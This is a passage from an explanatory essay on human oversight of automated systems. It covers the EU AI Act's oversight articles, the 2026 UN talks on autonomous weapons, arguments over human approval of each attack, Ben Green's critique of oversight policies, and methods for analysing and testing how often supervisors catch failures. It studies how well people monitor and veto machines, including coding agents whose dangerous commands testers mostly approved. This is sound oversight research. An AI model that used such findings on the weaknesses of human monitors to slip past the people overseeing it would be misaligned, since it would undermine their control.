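A veto covers at most the last two items. For systems that identify people at a distance, such as face recognition in a crowd, a veto isn't enough. With some exceptions for police and border authorities, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, so both are in the loop.

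Article 14 covers the knowledge and means people need for oversight, and Article 26 requires organisations using a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article sets a minimum time to intervene. A regulator could interpret the word "effectively" as requiring one, but a provider could also install a stop button and document it well without ever measuring whether anyone can press it in time.

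The Act excludes military systems and applies to cars and aircraft only indirectly, through the separate laws on those products. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists by name, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices.

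### The UN talks of 2026

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 member states, restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. Its members have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years. They decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new rule.

The *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), a group of government experts' draft as of December 2025, would require "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Its measures say that people should limit the types of targets and the duration, area and number of engagements. The weapon should not be able to change its mission significantly without human intervention. States should also ensure that someone can deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" that it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. A human veto would meet only part of this list, and because of the "and/or", a weapon that can deactivate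 itself could meet the last measure without a veto.

The experts adopted a later version by consensus on the night of 4 September 2026. All 128 member states agreed to its basic elements, according to Italy's disarmament mission (2026). But Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and others had weakened the text, which no longer refers to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. A supervisor would rely on these properties to foresee what a weapon will do, so a requirement for human judgement is weaker without them.

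Delegates also changed "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgment", so the wording no longer specifies that the control has to be human. A transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) shows that Israel supported the change because the old phrase suggested ongoing human control during an operation. According to United Nations records from the last evening, Turkey said it understood that the text does not require constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use.

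The review conference was supposed to decide what to do with these elements, but it ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty (Jurist, *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons*, 2026). The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia held that existing law was sufficient. The experts instead have 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument, and states will then decide whether it should be binding. The Swiss president of the conference called this a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

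| Rule | Is a veto enough? | Is a veto necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | No; it also requires testing, training and human judgement about how to use the weapon | No, but most weapons without one need senior approval |
| Article 14 | No; people must also understand and monitor the system | Normally yes; identifying people at a distance usually needs approval by two people |
| UN draft of December 2025 | No; people must also limit where, when and against what the weapon operates | No, if the weapon can deactivate itself |

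### Approval for every use of force

Some people think that no weapon should fire on a target until a person has approved that particular attack. In *Staying in the Loop* (2016), the roboticist Noel Sharkey ranks ways of supervising weapons and rejects any in which the weapon attacks unless a person vetoes it within a short time. People under time pressure tend to accept what the machine proposes, and under this rule they accept by doing nothing. Sharkey finds a system that requires approval acceptable only if the person has time to think about the target and doesn't merely confirm the machine's choice.

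One main reason for this view is that the law of war depends on facts that change. A truck may be a lawful target at noon and have a family standing beside it five minutes later. The other is responsibility. In its statement to the experts in March, Stop Killer Robots (2026) argued that meaningful accountability is possible only with meaningful human control, and Panama told the September session that control is needed to determine who is legally responsible for a war crime. Neither demanded separate approval for each shot in these statements, but both arguments can be used to support that demand.

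Opponents argue that some attacks leave no time for a person to intervene. A proposal at the September session would have had people "retain the capacity to give effect to" their judgement throughout a weapon's operation, which is close to requiring a usable veto. According to the United Nations transcript, Singapore objected that threats to an air-defence system arrive within seconds, too fast for anyone to intervene meaningfully.

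A simple calculation supports Singapore's position in some cases. Suppose a ship's radar picks up an incoming missile 10 kilometres away, flying at 700 metres per second, and the crew has to fire before it comes within 4 kilometres. The missile covers those 6 kilometres in about 8.6 seconds. A person who needs eight seconds to notice the missile and respond could approve one shot. If five missiles came at once, she could still approve only one, and the other four would probably hit the ship. Anyone who wants a person to approve every attack has to accept that loss or allow an exception.

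Even when such a system fires by itself, an officer still chooses to switch on the automatic mode for a certain sector and period, and can first close the area to friendly aircraft. The ICRC told the September session that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly. It opposed making the limits on targets, time and area optional. Canada did not regard the measures as cumulative obligations, and Russia later told the preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* that states should choose their own forms of control.

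The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes to ban autonomous weapons that target people, because a machine could easily attack someone who is wounded or surrendering. It would restrict other autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks and warships, because these do not become civilian objects the way a bus may when it carries soldiers in the morning and civilians in the afternoon.

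This would permit the defence of the ship and forbid a drone that hunts individuals, so it is a reasonable compromise between the two camps. Its weakness is that a system can misidentify its target, as the Patriot battery did when it mistook the Tornado for a missile and shot it down. The battery's crew also had about a minute to decide, so a lack of time cannot justify automatic fire for air defence in general. The argument holds for a salvo that arrives within seconds in an area without friendly traffic, and it weakens as the warning time or the amount of friendly traffic increases.

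### Do oversight rules ask the impossible?

The legal scholar Ben Green doubts the assumption behind most such rules. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies on software that helps officials make decisions, for example about bail or benefits. Some prohibited decisions made solely by software, some emphasised that officials could overrule it, and some required "meaningful" human input.

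Green argues that the evidence suggests people can't do what the policies expect of them. They accept wrong advice, overrule good advice and are poor at telling the two apart, and explanations have not reliably helped. Green also argues that the policies do harm by assuming people can do this. An agency can adopt a flawed system because an official will check it, then blame the official when the system fails, so the oversight rule creates Elish's crumple zone by law.

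Much of the evidence about drones, cars and coding agents suggests that giving people the power to intervene does not ensure that they will use it well. Anthropic's testers could refuse every dangerous command, but they approved most of them. Each of those approvals would have satisfied a rule requiring human approval.

But designers can reply that performance depends on how people work. In the experiment with engine gauges, people caught about a third of the faults the automation missed when its reliability was constant, and about four fifths when it varied. Sukkerd's explanations helped people reject plans that didn't suit them. These results refute the claim that people cannot oversee machines, but not Green's complaint that the policies accept a human overseer without any evidence that this particular person, with this display and workload, catches errors.

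Green wants institutions to take over part of the job. Before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to show that using one is appropriate and that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public should then be able to review that case, and the agency should need approval before it goes ahead. This puts the burden on people with time to think and power to refuse, which the official at the screen often lacks. Public review is harder for secret weapons, and agencies may come to write justifications without much thought, the way officials approve recommendations. An institution also can't respond to the branch in front of the drone, so in such cases it can only supplement the supervisor.

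Removing people altogether also carries risk. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he did not expect a real attack to begin with only five, which the software did not take into account. One success can't show how often people catch errors, and it would be wrong to design every system to depend on a supervisor like Petrov. But it does show why a low detection rate isn't by itself a reason to remove the supervisor. If she stops one dangerous action in seven, removing her lets that one through as well, unless something else would have stopped it.

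Tests are needed to establish whether human supervision adds anything to a particular automated system. Anthropic's testers would have added almost nothing to its automatic classifier, whereas cooperative people in the planner experiment found targets that the planner missed. Green's critique is strongest against rules that would treat these two cases alike.

### Analysing failures between two loops

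Some failures of supervision are visible on paper, before anybody builds the system. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, describe a method for finding them. It treats the person and the machine as two separate loops of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, which may run at very different speeds. The failures of interest occur where one loop passes something to the other:

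1. Draw the activities of the person and the machine side by side.
2. Mark each point where an action by one leads to something the other has to observe.
3. Apply a list of general failure types to each of these points.
4. Make each failure specific to the system.
5. Trace it back to its causes and forward to its effects.

Their example is an imaginary airport where software recommends landing sequences to air traffic controllers. A real incident in December 2023 inspired it. An aircraft had declared a fuel emergency, and an overloaded controller missed a chance to let it land earlier.

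One example is the moment when the software recommends a new sequence and the controller looks at it. The method includes six questions about the machine's output. The failures below are illustrations, and the one under stability comes from the paper.

| Property | Question | Possible failure |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | How often is the output acceptable? | The sequence puts two aircraft too close together |
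| Bias | Do the bad outputs have a pattern? | Small aircraft always go to the back |
| Variability | Does the same input give the same output? | Two controllers see different sequences |
| Stability | Does a small change in input change the output a lot? | The sequence keeps changing while the controller reads it |
| Uncertainty | Does the output show how sure the machine is? | A guess about remaining fuel looks like a measurement |
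| Robustness | Does performance decline gradually in unusual conditions? | The sequence makes no sense when a runway closes |

A second set of questions is about the person, who may use the output as its designers intended, rely on it when she shouldn't, ignore it or abuse it.

Larwood and colleagues trace the possible causes and effects of one failure, a recommendation that the controller can't understand. Conditions may be at the edge of what the software was designed for, or small changes in the data may keep altering the sequence. As a result, the controller may start to ignore the software even when it is right, or she may accept a sequence she doesn't understand. Each cause and effect calls for its own remedy. The software could warn her when conditions approach the limits of its design, or keep a sequence until a new one is clearly better. The airport could train controllers and watch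 for odd patterns in what they accept.

In this example the controller has to choose, so if she can't understand a recommendation, she uses her own plan and loses a little time. Suppose the airport later lets each new sequence take effect unless she rejects it within 20 seconds. The same failure would then put aircraft in an order that no person has understood. Engineers would therefore have to repeat the analysis whenever they move someone from in the loop to on the loop, even if the software stays the same.

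The method's main attractions are that it is inexpensive and can be used early. It can't show how often a failure will occur, and it finds only failures that the analysts think of. Larwood and colleagues give a worked example but don't compare the method with others, so it is unclear how much it finds that an experienced safety engineer would miss.

### Trials with planted failures

To learn how often a supervisor stops failures, experimenters have to cause some. In a trial with planted failures, they make the machine fail at moments she can't predict and record what she does. A hidden safeguard has to prevent harm if she misses a failure. For a search drone, that could be a second pilot who takes over just before the drone hits a branch.

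Suppose the commanders in such a trial supervise 840 descents. In 40 of them, the drone heads for an obstacle and reaches it ten seconds after the first visible sign. The results below are invented.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Failures in which a commander intervened at all | 32 of 40 (80%) |
| Failures stopped in time | 22 of 40 (55%) |
| Good descents stopped by mistake | 40 of 800 (5%) |
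| Time from first sign to the drone stopping, when a commander intervened | Median 8 seconds; more than 17 seconds in the slowest tenth |

A manufacturer could truthfully advertise that supervisors detect 80 percent of failures, even though 45 percent of all failures would have ended in a crash. Judging by the intervention times, about 29 of the 32 interventions would have come in time if the drone had descended slowly enough to give commanders 17 seconds before it reached the obstacle. Training commanders to notice more failures would not help in the ten cases where they noticed the failure but intervened too late.

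The results should include false stops, because a commander who halted every descent would score 100 percent on detection. For comparison, the trial should also repeat the same failures with only the drone's automatic safeguards to prevent a crash. If the safeguards alone would have prevented 20 of the 40 crashes, the commander should get credit only for those she prevented among the other 20.

If the veto worked in 22 of 40 failures, its true success rate could plausibly be between about 40 and 70 percent, and the range is wider if a few commanders produced all the data. A trial this small can reveal that a veto is useless, but it includes too few failures to show that one works very well.

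The frequency of failures also affects how well people catch them. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people search cluttered images for tools. People missed 7 percent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when only one image in a hundred did. A test with one bad descent in 21 therefore probably overstates how well commanders would catch failures that occur once in a thousand descents. But testing at that lower rate would take 40,000 descents to produce 40 failures. Airport security gets around this problem by inserting fictional weapons into X-ray images of real luggage during ordinary shifts. Drone crews could do something similar on training flights over several months, but not during a rescue.

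Tests with planted failures, like analysis on paper, cover only the failures somebody thought of. Past accidents and logs of near misses can suggest others to plant. A measured detection rate may also no longer apply after a software update, because the update may make failures rarer but harder to see, or shorten the intervention window by letting the drone fly faster.

A trial can also change who is responsible. If it shows a company that trained, attentive commanders stop 55 percent of such failures in time, and the company puts the drone into service anyway, it has accepted that they won't stop the other 45 percent in time. That may be reasonable, because the drone may still save more people than it harms. But after a crash, the company can't fairly tell a commander that preventing it was her job.
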